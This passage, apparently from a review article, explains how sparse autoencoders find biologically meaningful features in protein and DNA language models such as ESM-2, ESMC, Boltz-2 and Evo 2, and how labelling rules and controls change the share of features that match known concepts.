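One group of features responded to kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. Swiss-Prot labels the kinase domain as a single region, but three features in the group responded to different places within it. One activated at a helix and a strand just before the catalytic loop, where the reaction takes place, and the other two responded most strongly at different spots near the loop. These features are narrower than the Swiss-Prot label, but structural biologists have names for the places they mark.

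Another group of features responded to beta barrels, sheets of strands that curl into a tube. All three features examined matched the label for TonB-dependent receptors, barrels that bacteria use to import nutrients, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The first was specific to these receptors. The other two also activated on other beta barrels, which lowered their precision. The lowest F1 score would correspond to a precision of 0.44 if that feature found every receptor. "Beta barrel" is as good a biological concept as "TonB-dependent receptor", but the more general features scored lower because they were compared with a specific label. F1 therefore depends partly on which labels the database contains.

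The Swiss-Prot database also has gaps. One feature marks a single residue in the Nudix box, a motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. A second database, InterPro, listed a Nudix motif for the remaining protein, so Swiss-Prot was probably missing a label. A public review of the preprint raised the question of whether BLAST, a standard program that searches for proteins with similar sequences, would have found the same motif. If so, the feature is less useful for discovery, because biologists could already detect the motif by simpler means, but it still matches a concept they recognize.

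*Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* reports both effects using a wider set of labels from more than 20 annotation sources. Some SAE features picked out subdivisions of domains that the databases don't list, and some identified proteins that had a recognizable structural motif but no label for it.

Simon and Zou also looked for features that group residues by closeness in space. Starting from the residue where a feature was strongest, they averaged the feature's values over the two positions on either side along the chain, and separately over all residues within 6 ångströms in the folded structure. They compared both averages with those from shuffled values. Some features were concentrated along the chain, some in space and some in both. The SAE received no structures, so any spatial grouping came from the activations of a model that had seen only sequences.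 As with the attention maps, though, a feature could produce this pattern by activating on residues that vary together in evolution.

### Protein families and general patterns

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2 using TopK SAEs trained on one million sequences. For each feature they inspected, they lined up the proteins that activated it most strongly and coloured the structures by the feature's value. Many features corresponded to things a biologist might notice, such as helices, strands, short motifs, whole domains and bonds between cysteines.

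The sparse autoencoder (SAE) analysis found several features that responded to helices under particular conditions, such as at the start of a helix, only in buried helices or only in helices of a certain length, but it found no general "helix" feature. A probe trained on helix labels would combine these features into one score. The probe's success therefore shows that the label is easy to compute from the activations, while the SAE features suggest that the model may store the information in smaller pieces.

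Other features were specific to a protein family. One responded strongly to the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that let bacteria break down penicillin and related drugs, but only weakly to similar helices in other proteins. Adams and colleagues used each feature to predict whether a protein belonged to a given InterPro family, and called the feature family-specific if its F1 score exceeded 0.7 for at least one family. By contrast, a feature for disordered regions, stretches of chain with no fixed shape, responded in proteins from many families.

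The beta-lactamase feature marks a helix, but it could be detecting descent from a common ancestor. Biologists routinely use the concept "member of this family" and often infer it from sequence similarity, as a model could. It is a different concept from "helix", though, because "helix" applies equally to unrelated proteins.

The share of features that were family-specific depended partly on how the researchers set up the SAE. Allowing fewer active features per residue or enlarging the dictionary produced more family-specific features. In SAEs with 4,096 features and *k* = 64, these features were most common in the early-to-middle layers of ESM-2 and became rarer in later layers.

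Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* describes a similar effect for the newer ESMC models. A small dictionary may have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one may have separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) applied a Matryoshka SAE to the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 model that supplies ESMFold's input. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries of several sizes together, and the smallest must reconstruct the activations by itself. The first features therefore tend to cover general patterns, and later ones cover the details.

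Adams and colleagues then trained linear probes on the SAE's features to predict four protein properties, including secondary structure, melting temperature and location in the cell. These probes performed about as well as probes trained on ESM-2's raw activations, and better on secondary structure in most layers. Because many features are interpretable, the researchers could read the most heavily weighted ones as possible explanations. Some corresponded to known causes of heat stability or cell location, while others had no known function.

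*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* found features that went with higher melting temperatures in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. These included known stabilizing elements, such as disulfide bonds (links between two cysteines), and residues that nobody had previously linked to stability. Experts still had to work out by hand what most of the features meant.

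Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, trained some SAEs on the activations of individual residues and others on one combined set of activations per protein. They also trained transcoders, a variant that predicts one layer's activations from another's instead of rebuilding its own input. MIT News gives an example in which 480 neurons become about 20,000 features.

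Many of the whole-protein features matched terms in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes and their products do, which ranges from very general terms to very specific ones. Protein families and functions were the most common subjects. Individual features corresponded, for example, to the NAD kinase family and to proteins involved in smell and taste. An SAE trained on whole proteins can't show which residues a feature depends on, so its features tend to describe entire proteins. This may partly explain why families and functions were so common here, whereas Simon and Zou found many binding sites and motifs.

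Separate models seem to yield largely the same features. *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* compares SAEs trained on ESM-2 with SAEs trained on ESM-3, which also learned from protein structures. It reports that 78% of the features had a counterpart in the other model, against 14.2% in a comparison with shuffled data. The shared features are therefore unlikely to arise by chance in one model's training, but biases in the data could also produce them, since both models learn from similar protein sequences.

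### The 16,384 features of ESMC

The largest catalogue of protein features so far comes from ESMC, which Biohub released on May 27, 2026. The accompanying preprint, by Candido, Hayes and colleagues, is *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*. According to Yoo's lecture slides of the same title, the researchers trained SAEs on every layer of three ESMC models, using 8 billion tokens (essentially residues) and dictionaries of 8,192 to 131,072 features.

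The main analysis covers layer 60 of the 80-layer, 6-billion-parameter ESMC model. The researchers chose this layer because, according to Biohub, representations about three quarters of the way through a model often work best for other tasks. A TopK SAE converts each residue's 2,560 activations into 16,384 features, of which at most 64 are active. The researchers set the number of features before training, so it isn't a count of the concepts in ESMC.

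There were too many features to study by hand, so the team built an automated pipeline. AI agents, most of them running on GPT-5, examined the Swiss-Prot proteins that activated a feature most strongly, along with their annotations and secondary structure. The agents proposed a description of the feature, checked it against proteins they had not yet seen and revised it if necessary. Each finished entry summarizes the concept, lists example proteins and describes where in those proteins the feature activates. Because the agents worked from Swiss-Prot entries, their descriptions use terms that biologists already had.

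Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, list how many features fall into each category.

| Category in the descriptions | Features |
|---|---|
| Structural motifs | 3,096 |
| Sites that bind small molecules or ions | 2,984 |
| Domains | 2,254 |
| Association with membranes | 1,938 |
| Disordered regions | 1,431 |
| Catalytic function | 1,189 |
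| Interaction sites | 1,003 |
| Unusual amino acid composition | 967 |
| Chemical modifications | 698 |
| Repeats | 284 |
| Sequence motifs | 269 |
| Everything else | 271 |

One of the features responds to the nucleophilic elbow, a sharp turn in the chain that holds the reactive part of an enzyme in position. Unlike the beta-lactamase helix, this arrangement evolved independently in many protein families. According to a news summary of the preprint by Biohub and EvolutionaryScale, the feature switched on at the elbow in 75 of 99 enzymes, which had 25 different overall structures, so membership in a single family can't explain the result.

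The feature may still depend on sequence more than on shape. Nucleophilic elbows often contain a short pattern (G, any residue, S, any residue, G), and a detector for this pattern would also work across unrelated families. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test elbows that lack the pattern and stretches that contain it but don't form an elbow. Hu and colleagues also list a second feature whose description mentions the nucleophilic elbow, so the dictionary splits the concept.

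The features also help predict measurements that were not used to train them. According to the same news summary, a linear model based on 108 of them predicted how mutations change the activity of Src, a human kinase. The correlation between the predicted and measured rankings was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Hu and colleagues tested whether the features contain enough information to classify enzymes. They collected 4,868 microbial enzymes from 161 subclasses, defined by the kind of reaction each enzyme catalyses. They represented each protein only by the names of its 64 strongest features, without their values, and trained a logistic regression on 80% of the proteins. It predicted the correct subclass for 78.9% of the rest. The same method with runs of three residues as input reached 57.3%. BLAST, which assigned each protein the subclass of its closest match, reached 80.5%, but it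 found no match for 123 of the 974 test proteins. For those, the correct subclass was among the regression's top five predictions 62.1% of the time.

In a harder test, the classifier had to assign enzymes to one of seven broad classes without having seen any example from their subclass. It was right 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% using runs of three residues and 14.3% by guessing. Accuracy was highest, at 68.3%, for hydrolases, which use water to split molecules and often have characteristic catalytic sites. It was lowest, at 22.6%, for isomerases, which rearrange the atoms within a molecule. Biologists define isomerases by the outcome of the reaction, which quite different catalytic sites can produce. The features therefore seem to fit the human classification best where it follows the physical make-up of the enzyme.

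The most informative feature for transferases, the class that includes kinases, is described mainly in terms of the phosphate-binding motif introduced earlier. Biologists found this motif by comparing sequences long before protein language models existed. Many other proteins also bind phosphate, so the feature alone is weak evidence of an enzyme's class, and the classifier gets its accuracy from combining features.

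### Models that predict complexes

Most of the models discussed so far learned from sequences alone. Boltz-2 predicts the structure of complexes, such as a protein and a drug molecule, and how tightly their parts bind. It learned from known structures, so finding structural concepts in it is less surprising. Applying SAEs to Boltz-2 still tests whether they can find such concepts in a network that processes pairs of residues as well as single ones.

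For a chain of 300 residues, Boltz-2 keeps 300 lists of activations for the residues and another 90,000 for the pairs. An ordinary SAE would produce a separate set of features for each pair, far too many to interpret. Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, solved this by summarizing the pairs first. They used a form of singular value decomposition, a technique that finds the main patterns in a large table. It gives each residue a short list of scores for its role in the table's rows and columns. The encoder receives these scores along with the residue's own activations and produces a single set of features, *hᵢ* for residue *i*. From these, the decoder rebuilds both the residue's activations and the activations for each pair:

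ẑ(i, j) = R·hᵢ + C·hⱼ + b,

where *R* and *C* are learned tables of weights and *b* is an offset.

This simplification limits which concepts the SAE can represent. In the earlier contact map with five residues, residue 40 touches residue 130, and 70 touches 100. In any sum of the form above, the values for these two pairs have the same total as those for 40 with 100 and 70 with 130, which don't touch. The decoder therefore can't give both contacts a high value and both non-contacts a low one. PairSAE is better suited to finding a residue's role, such as lying in a membrane or forming part of an active site, than its particular partners.

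Migliorini and colleagues compared the features with annotations from UniProt, which includes Swiss-Prot, and counted how many concepts had at least one feature with an F1 of 0.5 or more. Like Simon and Zou, they calculated recall in two ways. The stricter counts every labelled residue, and the looser counts a whole complex as found if the feature activates at any labelled residue in it.

| Source of the candidates | Concepts matched, strict recall | Concepts matched, loose recall |
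|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the last layer of ESM-2 650M | 0.8% | 19.7% |
| PairSAE, middle layer of Boltz-2 | 29.1% | 53.2% |
| PairSAE, last layer of Boltz-2 | 24.0% | 49.6% |

The choice of recall makes a large difference, especially for the neurons. The gap between the first row and the others has at least two possible causes, because the comparison changes both the model and the method. Boltz-2 may represent these concepts more clearly because it learned from structures, or the SAE may separate them better than neurons do. Testing Boltz-2's own neurons would help distinguish the two.

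Some matches were close under either definition of recall. One feature picked out the active site of proteases, enzymes that cut other proteins, with an F1 of 0.93. It activated on HIV protease, whose active site forms where two copies of the protein meet. A feature for disulfide bonds had an F1 of 0.79 with strict recall and 0.81 with loose recall.

A linear model using 291 of the 16,384 features also accounted for about 53% of the variation in the binding strengths that Boltz-2 predicted. Most of the ten most influential features in each layer were active on the drug-like molecules rather than the protein. Databases have few annotations for parts of such molecules, so Migliorini and colleagues couldn't match these features to known concepts.

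## Genes, motifs and ancestry in models trained on DNA

Protein models learn from sequences that biologists have already prepared by finding the genes, translating them into amino acids and storing one protein per record. A genomic language model learns from long runs of A, C, G and T, in which nothing marks where a gene begins, which of DNA's two strands carries it or whether the stretch codes for a protein. "Gene" and "exon" can therefore count as recovered concepts in a DNA model, whereas a protein model's input was prepared using them.

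Most of the evidence comes from Evo 2. The preprint appeared in February 2025, and *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*. The interpretability company Goodfire worked with the team on the sparse autoencoders.

### How protein shape gets into DNA

Brixi and colleagues first tested Evo 2 using only its outputs. They changed single bases around the starts of thousands of genes and recorded how much each change lowered the probability the model assigned to the sequence. Changes within the start codon, the three bases that open a coding sequence, had a strong effect. In each codon after that, changes to the first two bases had a larger effect than changes to the third.

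The genetic code explains this three-base pattern. There are 64 codons and 20 amino acids, and most amino acids have several codons, which usually differ in the third base. GAA and GAG, for example, both specify glutamate (E). A mutation from one to the other leaves the protein unchanged, so natural selection tends not to remove it, and third bases vary more between related species than the other two. A network therefore predicts protein-coding DNA best if it tracks which base of the codon comes next.

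Selection on proteins also leaves information about their shape in the DNA. In the invented hairpin from earlier, the third and twelfth residues touch, and in 90% of the relatives one is K and the other E. The codons for K are AAA and AAG, and those for E are GAA and GAG, so they differ only in the first base. For these two residues, the first bases are numbers 7 and 34 in the gene. The immediate neighbours of base 34 don't determine whether it is A or G, but if base 7 is A, the best prediction is 90% for G. Linking the two positions therefore improves a DNA model's predictions, as it does a protein model's, although the link now spans 27 bases. One turn of a helix takes about 3.6 residues, or 11 bases, and residues facing a protein's interior tend to repel water, so codons for water-repelling residues often recur at roughly that spacing.

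Evo 2's probabilities also reflected differences in which stop codons organisms use. Most species end a coding sequence with TAA, TAG or TGA, but some ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms, use only TGA. When the team inserted these codons too early in genes, the drop in probability depended on which ones act as stops in that species. For ciliates, the model needed 4,000 to 8,000 bases of surrounding DNA to make this distinction, presumably to identify the kind of organism.

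### Searching 32,768 features

The main SAE was trained on layer 26 of the 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. It turns the 4,096 activations for each base into 32,768 features. It is a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest values across a whole batch of bases, so an average of 64 features are active per base but a complicated stretch can use more than a simple one. Half of the SAE's one billion training bases came from bacteria and archaea, and half from gene-rich regions of 16 species with cell nuclei, including humans. Goodfire trained SAEs on several layers and, according to its *Interpreting Evo 2*, concentrated on layer 26 because it had the most interesting biological features on a first inspection.

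The SAE's training used no labels, but the search through its features did. Brixi and colleagues looked for features that were more active in stretches with a given annotation than elsewhere, a procedure they call contrastive feature search. For exons and introns, they ranked each feature by

score = Σ fᵢ · (4mᵢ − 3),

where fᵢ is the feature's value at base *i*, and mᵢ is 1 if the annotation covers that base and 0 if it doesn't. A labelled base adds the feature's value to the score, and an unlabelled base subtracts three times the value. Suppose that a feature has a value of 1 at 100 exon bases and 20 other bases. It scores 100 − 60 = 40. A broader feature, active at 300 exon bases and 120 others, scores 300 − 360 = −60. With equal values everywhere, a feature scores above zero only if more than three quarters of its active bases carry the label.

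The team applied this formula to 50 exon-rich segments of human chromosome 1 and kept the 20 highest-scoring features. It then inspected the most frequent ones by eye and chose one each to represent coding sequence, introns, exon starts and exon ends. It calculated F1 scores on a sample of 1,000 human genes. For exon starts, it counted the first 25 bases of an exon as correct, a width it chose to suit the feature's behaviour, so this score partly measures how well the team had described the feature. For exon ends, it counted only the last base.

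Each of these choices favoured familiar biology. Arc Institute's public website, the *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, adds another filter, since it displays features that correspond to known genomic concepts and ranks them by classification accuracy. Many have very high F1 scores, according to the site, as one would expect at the top of such a ranking. The displayed features show that some of the 32,768 features match biological concepts, but they give little idea of what a typical feature responds to.

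### Genes, exons and broken reading frames

In the bacterium *E. coli*, the search found features for the DNA between genes and for open reading frames, with separate features for those on each strand. An open reading frame is an unbroken run of codons from a start codon to a stop codon. The search also found features for the genes of transfer RNA (tRNA) and ribosomal RNA (rRNA), which cells use directly. tRNA brings amino acids to the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, and rRNA makes up much of the ribosome.

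The RNA genes have changed little during evolution, so a feature could match them by responding to sequences the model saw in training. Coding sequences vary far more, yet the feature that marks them in human DNA also activates on bacterial open reading frames. Humans and bacteria share nearly the same codon table but few of the other signals around their genes, so this feature probably responds to codon statistics.

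Other features mark introns, the first bases of an exon after an intron and the last base of an exon before one. Brixi and colleagues applied them to the woolly mammoth, whose genome Evo 2 had not trained on, and the features lined up with the exons of the gene PDK3. This is a modest test because the team took the exon positions from the African elephant, a close relative whose genome was in Evo 2's training data. The team also trained a small classifier on Evo 2's activations, which gives broader evidence. It separated exon bases from other bases in eight species left out of its training, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.99.

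A frameshift is harder to detect because most of the letters stay the same. The sequence ATG GCT GAA AAA encodes the amino acids M, A, E and K. Deleting the fourth base gives ATG CTG AAA AA, which starts with M, L and K, and every later codon shifts too. Brixi and colleagues mutated human genes and looked for features that ranked among the top 20 for both frameshifts and premature stop codons, but not for milder mutations. Three features met these criteria, all from a second SAE trained without bacterial DNA, and the team studied one of them.

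That feature activates immediately after a frameshift, so it seems to depend on the break in the reading frame itself rather than on the stop codons that soon turn up by chance in the wrong frame. Because three of the 64 codons are stops, the first one in random DNA would come about 64 bases after the frameshift on average.

For helices and strands, the team calculated labels from AlphaFold's predicted structures of *E. coli* proteins. It correlated each feature's values along every coding sequence with these labels and selected the feature with the highest average correlation for each shape. Both features identify local protein shape, although the model received only DNA. The published images of their activity on folded proteins look cleaner than the raw values because the researchers averaged the values over each codon and smoothed them along the chain.

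### Motifs in a large model and a small one

The proteins that attach to regulatory motifs in DNA are called transcription factors. To look for such motifs in Evo 2, Brixi and colleagues took 1,000 human promoters, here the 1,000 bases before the point where the cell starts copying a gene. For each feature active in at least 50 of them, they collected the 31 bases around every activation, discarded the most repetitive stretches and lined up the rest. The information content of each column is

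information = 2 + Σ p · log₂ p,

where *p* is the share of each base in the column. A column that always has an A contains 2 bits, a column with equal amounts of A and G contains 1, and an even mix of all four bases contains 0. The team ranked features by how sharply this quantity peaked, selected some by hand and compared the resulting patterns with a database of known motifs. Several closely resembled binding sites of human transcription factors. The ranking favoured patterns with the typical shape of a motif, but it didn't use the known motifs themselves.

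In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) found transcription factor motifs in a much smaller model, HyenaDNA-small-32k, which was trained only on the human reference genome. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the model's third layer and compared the features with motif annotations on chromosome 14. The table shows their four motif features, listed by the motifs' database codes, and two features for single DNA letters.

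| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif MA1596.1 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Motif MA2121.1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Motif MA0829.3 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Motif MA0052.5 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| The letter C | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| The letter G | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The feature for G misses nearly two thirds of the Gs, even though the input contains the letters explicitly. Low recall for a motif is therefore weak evidence that the model represents it poorly, since the SAE may have divided the motif among several features. The labels also mark any stretch that resembles a known motif, and many such stretches never bind a transcription factor in a living cell. Guan and colleagues showed that single features track these letter patterns, but not that the model distinguishes stretches that bind a transcription factor from those that don't.

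### The prophage feature

A prophage is the DNA of a virus that has inserted itself into a bacterium's genome. Brixi and colleagues found a feature for prophages by comparing regions that the annotation program geNomad labeled as viral with the surrounding DNA in 100 genomes. In *E. coli*, the feature also activated on a CRISPR array, where the bacterium keeps short pieces of DNA from past invaders. These pieces, called spacers, sit between copies of a repeated sequence.

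The team then scrambled the spacers in the array, which didn't change the feature's activity even though the spacers no longer contained virus DNA. Replacing each repeat with a different random sequence removed the activity. Using the same random sequence for every repeat removed it only at the first two spacers. Apparently the feature responds here to whatever lies between regular repeats, once enough repeats have occurred. Brixi and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and hasn't simply memorized virus sequences. That is reasonable, but a biologist wouldn't classify a scrambled spacer as virus DNA.

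*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the same feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It activated cleanly on the prophages in some genomes but was noisy in others. After smoothing and filtering, the feature, which the SAE learned without labels, had an average score of 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is close to the 0.680 scored by a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations to find prophages, but not to the roughly 0.79 scored by geNomad, the best existing tool.

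Lindsey and colleagues also reviewed 305 regions that at least two of the DNA models they tested had flagged as prophages but the reference annotations didn't list. They judged only 22 to be likely prophages. They argue that most of the 305 are other kinds of mobile DNA with a similar composition and structure. Biologists define a prophage by its viral origin, but these models may be using a broader category of DNA that moves between genomes.

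### Distances on the tree of life

Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (August 2025) looked for a representation of how closely two species are related, a concept that no single stretch of DNA contains. The study used more than 2,400 bacterial species from a database of evolutionary trees. It measured the distance between two species as the total length of the branches connecting them, which is proportional to the number of mutational differences in 120 genes.

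The researchers sampled 4,000-base regions at random from each species, covering about 5% of its genome. If they had compared the same gene across species, the activations would have been similar simply because the inputs were similar. They averaged the layer 24 activations over the last 2,000 bases of every region, which gave one point per species in activation space.

On a curved surface, straight-line distance understates how far apart distant points are. If three species sit at the two ends and the middle of a half circle of radius 1, the end species are 2 apart in a straight line but 3.14 apart along the curve. Each is 1.41 from the middle species, so adding the two steps gives 2.83, which is much closer to the distance along the curve. The Goodfire team used the same idea in many dimensions. It linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours, the smallest number that connected all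 the species, then measured each link by the angle between the two species' activations and added up the links along the shortest path.

These path lengths rose roughly linearly with evolutionary distance, except at the largest distances. Nearly all of those involved the Mycoplasmatales, bacteria with no cell walls and very small genomes.

The researchers also fitted a flat, ten-dimensional projection so that the angle between two species would directly match their distance on the tree. The correlation was 0.98 for the species used in fitting and about 0.9 for whole branches of the tree that were left out. The second figure is more reliable because the projection is a trained probe and can overfit. The projection accounted for about 70% of the variation between the points, so the surface seems to be mostly flat, with additional curvature.

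It is less clear whether this is the biologists' concept of ancestry. Related bacteria tend to have similar DNA composition, such as the proportion of G and C and a preference for certain codons. Goodfire found that a program given only the frequencies of runs of up to four bases could predict positions in the flat projection with a correlation of about 0.9. Evo 2 may therefore represent composition, which usually follows descent. This could be tested on unrelated bacteria whose DNA has drifted towards the same composition. If their activations were close together, the model would be tracking composition rather than ancestry.

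A small outside test also found ancestry easy to detect. CAIRN Institute's *Can a DNA Language Model Tell You Where a Gene Starts?* (2026) applied an Evo 2 SAE to 1,500 pieces of DNA from three plants and two mammals. The SAE's features separated plants from animals perfectly and humans from mice with an AUC of 0.774. They were much worse at separating human promoters from the genes themselves (0.545, barely above chance). However, mammalian genes are mostly introns, so this task differs from recognizing coding sequence.

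### Why single features miss a curve

Suppose a model represents a concept as an angle θ on a circle, with activations (cos θ, sin θ). A probe that uses only the first coordinate gives the same result at 60 and 300 degrees. Both coordinates together identify every point, and an SAE with four features, pointing right, up, left and down, could rebuild the whole circle.

The sparsity penalty discourages this compact solution. At 45 degrees, two of the four features would each need a value of 0.71, for a total of 1.41. A fifth feature pointing at 45 degrees could represent the same point alone with a value of 1. Adding another feature halfway between two neighbouring directions lowers the total for points there too, and so on. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), SAEs trained on points from a circle kept lowering their loss in this way until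 they had dozens of features, each covering a short arc. Such an SAE may use features on a common curve that it could have used for rarer concepts.

Someone who inspected such features one by one would find many detectors for narrow ranges of the angle but no feature for the angle itself. For the tree of life, the equivalent would be a list of features for particular groups of bacteria, with no feature for relatedness. F1 scores wouldn't reveal relatedness either, because they compare a feature with a yes-or-no label, and relatedness is a distance between two species.

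In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found that real SAEs often fall between the compact solution and the tiled one, with many overlapping features, some more specific than others. They recommend searching for groups of features that tend to activate together or exclude each other. In tests with known curves, this method recovered the shapes without labels.

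A familiar concept can thus look like unrelated fragments, which would make a model seem more alien than it is. A model can also seem less alien than it is. The Goodfire researchers could recognize the tree because biologists had already measured it, but no such measurements exist for a curved concept that science lacks.

### Predicting disease and explaining the prediction

Evo 2's activations also contain information about which human mutations cause disease, although the only human genome in its training data was the reference genome. In *Interpretable variant effect prediction*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless variants in ClinVar, a database of human genetic variants. The probe's AUC was 0.997 on 839,000 single-base changes and 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which were absent from its training data.

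The probe multiplies features together at each position before averaging over a stretch of DNA, because averaging each feature separately loses information about which features occur together. Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* gives the example of a protein that binds RNA only where a certain motif lies on an exposed loop. Suppose a motif feature and a loop feature are both 1 at one position and 0 at another. Each averages 0.5, as it would if the motif were at one position and the loop at the other. The average of their product is 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second.

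To explain predictions, the researchers trained further probes on known annotations, such as splice sites (the places where the cell cuts out introns) and protein domains. They ran these probes on the DNA with and without the mutation. If the probability of a splice site fell from 0.95 to 0.10, the mutation would probably disrupt splicing. The dataset *EVEE* (2026) contains roughly 4,900 such probe outputs for each of about 4.25 million variants. A language model then writes an explanation based on the changes in these outputs. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* reports that another language model graded the explanations for 154 well-studied variants at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations based only on background information.

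The accuracy and the explanations come from different probes. The annotation probes cover only known biological mechanisms, but the disease probe can also use patterns in the activations that biologists have no name for. A disease prediction could therefore be correct and come with a plausible explanation that is not the basis for the prediction. Researchers could estimate how much the known concepts contribute by predicting disease from the annotation probes' 4,900 outputs alone and measuring how much accuracy drops.

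## How many features match a known concept, and what the controls show

Biologists can name most of the features described so far, and researchers often picked them for that reason, so they may not be typical. Published figures for the share of features with a label range from under 20% to 100%.

| Features | Share with a label | What earns a label |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 8M, Simon and Zou | under 20% | F1 above 0.5 with a Swiss-Prot concept |
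| ESM-C, Lu and colleagues | 21.3% | A better score on new proteins than an untrained dictionary |
| RumiFold after function training, Lu and colleagues | 13.7% | The same |
| ESM-2 8M, Setlur and colleagues | 87% to 95% | Any association that beats shuffled residues |
| ESMC 6B, Biohub | 100% | A description written by an AI agent |

Two teams studied ESM-2 8M and got very different results. Both used the same type of SAE with a dictionary of 10,240 features. Their training data and settings differed, but most of the difference in results probably comes from what each team accepted as a label.

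### A fifth or a quarter of the same dictionary

Simon and Zou's figures seem to conflict. Their preprint reports that fewer than 20% of features are labelled across layers, but the highest count for one layer, 2,548, is 25% of the layer's 10,240 features. The likely reason is double counting. According to the methods section, 2,548 is the number of feature-concept pairs, so a feature that matches two concepts is counted twice.

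One feature can easily match two concepts because some of the labels overlap. For example, the list has one label for transit peptides of any kind (short tags that direct a protein to a compartment of the cell) and another for mitochondrial transit peptides. If 2,548 is a count of feature-concept pairs, fewer than 2,048 features could produce it by matching about one and a quarter concepts each. However, a figure caption in the preprint describes 2,548 as a number of features, so this explanation isn't certain.

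### More concepts, fewer labelled features

Lu and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on what RumiFold stores about each residue while folding a protein, both before and after the model learned to predict Gene Ontology terms. They trained another SAE on the ESM-C features that RumiFold takes as input. Their labels covered 562 concepts for residues and 8,714 for whole proteins. A feature got a label only if it predicted the concept in new proteins more accurately than an equally large, untrained dictionary did. Under this rule, 1.1% of the untrained dictionary's features also got a label, which gives a rough estimate of how often features get labels by chance.

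They also counted how many concepts had a feature dedicated to them.

| SAE trained on | Labelled features | Domains and motifs (of 179) | Binding sites (of 141) | Active sites (of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-C features | 21.3% | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| RumiFold before function training | 13.6% | 50 | 32 | 13 |
| RumiFold after function training | 13.7% | 64 | 35 | 19 |

The labelled share fell by about a third from ESM-C to the final RumiFold, but the number of concepts with a dedicated feature nearly doubled, from 61 to 118. Most of ESM-C's labelled features detect protein families, and many features can share one family label. The labelled share is therefore a poor measure of how many human concepts a model contains.

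Family and domain detectors are the most common features in RumiFold too. Only about one feature in a hundred was specific to a kind of residue, such as the histidines that bind the small molecule ubiquinone (F1 of 0.96) or cysteines in disulfide bonds (0.75).

### One feature under three rules

An invented example shows how much the rule matters. In 100 proteins of 200 residues each, two residues per protein bind zinc. A feature is also active on two residues per protein, and 20 of its 200 active residues bind zinc. Its precision and recall are both 20/200, so its F1 score is 0.1 and it gets no label at a threshold of 0.5.

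Shuffling the feature's active positions within each protein gives each one a 1% chance of landing on a zinc-binding residue. The expected overlap is therefore 2 residues, and a hundred shuffles would almost never give more than 9, so the real overlap of 20 is highly significant. A rule based only on significance would label the feature "binds zinc", even though 90% of the residues that activate it don't bind zinc.

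The untrained dictionary helps prevent a different mistake. Suppose the proteins contain 260 cysteines, 120 of which bind zinc. A feature that activates on every cysteine has a precision of 0.46, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.52. It passes the 0.5 threshold for zinc binding although it only detects one letter of the input. An untrained dictionary could easily contain a cysteine detector too, and a feature would then need a score above 0.52 to be labeled as a zinc feature.

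| Invented feature | F1 for "binds zinc" | F1 above 0.5 | Beats untrained dictionary | Beats shuffled residues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak association | 0.10 | no | no | yes |
| Cysteine detector | 0.52 | yes | no | yes |
| Zinc-site detector | 0.80 | yes | yes | yes |

### Significant but weak associations

Setlur and colleagues tested each feature against InterPro labels, sequence motifs, position in the chain and the local geometry of the protein's backbone. For geometry, they described the 21 residues around each position with 44 numbers, including measures of curvature, twist, nearby contacts and amino acid composition. They trained a classifier for each feature to predict from these numbers where the feature would be active. They counted a feature as annotated if any method did significantly better than it did on shuffled residues, after correcting for the thousands of tests.

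They used PR-AUC, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall, to measure how well geometry predicts a feature. A perfect predictor scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.01 because a typical feature is active on about 1% of a protein's residues. Most of the significant features scored below 0.3. Combining their figures gives the approximate shares in the last row of this table.

| Share of all features | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
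|---|---|---|---|
| InterPro labels on residues | 42.0% | 61.5% | 67.7% |
| Sequence motifs | 69.3% | 77.6% | 77.2% |
| Geometry | 84.4% | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| Any method | 86.5% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| Geometry with PR-AUC above 0.3 | about 4% | about 17% | about 8% |

When features must also have predictive strength, the share that match geometric annotations drops to the same range as the other teams' strict figures. Setlur and colleagues note that significance doesn't measure predictive strength, and they concentrate on features above 0.3. The same gap between significance and predictive strength appeared on 50,000 families of little-studied proteins found by sequencing DNA from the environment. More than 90% of the features active there had significant geometric annotations, but only 169 to 420 of the 10,240 features in each layer had a median PR-AUC above 0.5.

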